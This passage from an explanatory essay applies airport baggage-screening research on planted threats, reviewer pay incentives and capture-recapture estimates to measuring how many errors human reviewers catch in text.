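Many airports plant fake threats to measure how well their staff search baggage. In threat image projection, software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. Planting threats also makes them less rare, which should reduce the prevalence effect.

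In 2025, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners had seen over four years at a European airport. They first asked how many planted threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured this as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from chance. If an airport multiplies the number of planted threats by k, reliability changes from r to

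kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

so doubling the number raises a reliability of 0.7 to 0.82.

A screener had to see between 93 and 189 planted threats, depending on the half-year, for their score to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to sort people into two rough groups. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a low score has consequences for someone, required between 357 and 728. Even the lower standard takes a long time to reach with text. If 3% of claims are planted errors, a reviewer has to check about 3,300 claims to encounter 100 planted errors, which takes about 110 hours at two minutes per claim. A developer can compare large groups of reviewers much sooner.

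The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. A screener whose score on planted threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing one of these tests. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than for planted threats. A developer can therefore use planted errors to rank reviewers, but the results will probably overstate the share of real errors that reviewers find.

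Some planted threats are easy to spot because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners search images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimate that the overall miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8% without these odd angles. Leaving out the simplest bags had a larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

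Text probably has both problems. A planted date may clash with another date in the same answer, and a program that plants errors at random will put many of them in sentences that are easy to check. In the test by Iwamoto and colleagues, GPT-5.4 did much worse on newspapers' real errors than on planted ones, and human reviewers may well show a similar gap.

Reviewers can also learn to look specifically for planted errors. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. The researchers recommend replacing easy images when the average score approaches 90%. A company that plants only wrong dates should expect its reviewers to become good at checking dates, and perhaps worse at checking everything else. Feedback can also mislead screeners, who may wrongly conclude that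 a bag is safe when told it contains no planted threat.

The airport had no usable record of false alarms. Developers can keep one by counting how often reviewers flag claims that auditors have confirmed as true.

Planted errors can show how good reviewers are and when they tire. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on security research, describes a study of airport screeners with a high workload. Their detection rate had dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift continued. The newsletter recommends breaks.

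### Reading to the end and paying for errors

Some reviewers miss an error because they stop reading before they reach it. De Langis and colleagues found that raters often skip the ends of responses. They suggested asking comprehension questions about the later part, but did not test this. A rater could answer "Which year does the last paragraph mention?" without knowing whether the year is right. If every question concerns the last paragraph, raters may also learn to jump straight to it. A developer could measure the problem more directly by planting errors at random positions and comparing how often raters catch them at each position.

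Buser and colleagues mention that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, but they did not study the effect. Simple arithmetic suggests what such payments might do for text reviewers. If a reviewer earns a bonus B for each correct flag and loses a penalty F for each false alarm, she gains on average by flagging any claim whose chance of being false is above

F / (B + F).

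A reviewer who is paid a bonus for each false claim she flags, with no penalty for flagging true ones, should flag everything. If the bonus is $1 and the penalty is $0.25, she should flag any claim with more than a 20% chance of being false. A developer could use these amounts to make a reluctant reviewer flag more readily.

Getting reviewers to look things up costs much more. Suppose one claim in ten is false and a two-minute search reveals 70% of the false ones. A bonus of $1 per error found would then earn a reviewer an average of seven cents per search, or $2.10 an hour. Matching the median wage of $15 an hour in the survey of data workers would take a bonus of about $7 per error. This may help explain why learners who were offered a small bonus still reported so few of a chatbot's errors.

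### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Two reviewers who work separately can produce an estimate of the errors that both of them missed, even if nobody knows how many there were. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, the total is 20. In general, with a and b errors on the two lists and c on both,

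estimated total = ab/c = 12 × 10/6 = 20.

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives the formula (a − c)(b − c)/c for the number of errors remaining. The mathematician George Pólya proposed the estimate in the 1970s, and Klazar's *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) models mathematically when it performs well.

Biologists use the same idea to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many marked ones are in a second catch. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, examine this method in software inspection, where an estimate of the remaining defects can help a team decide whether to stop.

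With so few errors, the estimate is rough. If the two lists had shared five errors instead of six, the estimated total would be 24, and if they had shared seven, it would be 17. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that such methods can produce extreme overestimates and underestimates in software inspection.

The estimate also assumes that an error the first reviewer found is no easier for the second to find than any other error. One reviewer can be better than the other without affecting the estimate, but it can be far off if some errors are harder for both to find. *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, a page by the volunteer book proofreaders at Distributed Proofreaders, notes that some errors are harder to find than others.

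Suppose two reviewers check a text that has 20 easy errors, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each reviewer finds about 20 errors, and about 16.4 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 20/16.4, or about 24, so only about one error seems to remain unfound when about 16 actually do.

Passages that both reviewers skip cause the same problem. If the text in the first example had another 20 errors near the end, where neither reviewer looked, neither list would change. The estimate would still be 4 remaining errors, but the true number would be 24. Reviewers who see the same highlights or each other's marks will also find too many of the same errors.

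The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on citations and the other on dates, their lists will overlap little even if each finds most of the errors of that kind. False alarms raise the estimate too. Three on the first reviewer's list would raise it from 20 to 25, so someone should confirm the errors before counting them.

A developer can reduce the problem of skipped passages by having one reviewer start at the end of the text, or by comparing a reviewer's list of errors with a model's. The model will process the whole text, but it may still have trouble with the same plausible falsehoods that people struggle to detect.

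A list of planted errors can also replace one reviewer. If a reviewer finds 6 of 10 planted errors and 12 real ones, the estimated number of real errors is again 12/0.6, or 20. But if planted errors are easier to find and she found only 40% of the real ones, the true number is 30.

Reviewers can then use the estimated number of remaining errors in the ranking rule. If the 20 estimated errors were in a set of 200 claims and the reviewers corrected the 16 they found, about 4 of the other 184 claims are still false, an error rate of 2.2%. With the invented figures for harm, detection and time, checking these claims again has a priority of 0.10, compared with 0.47 at the start, so the reviewers should move on to claims that nobody has checked. But if both reviewers skipped the last paragraphs, those paragraphs still have the original error rate and should come first.
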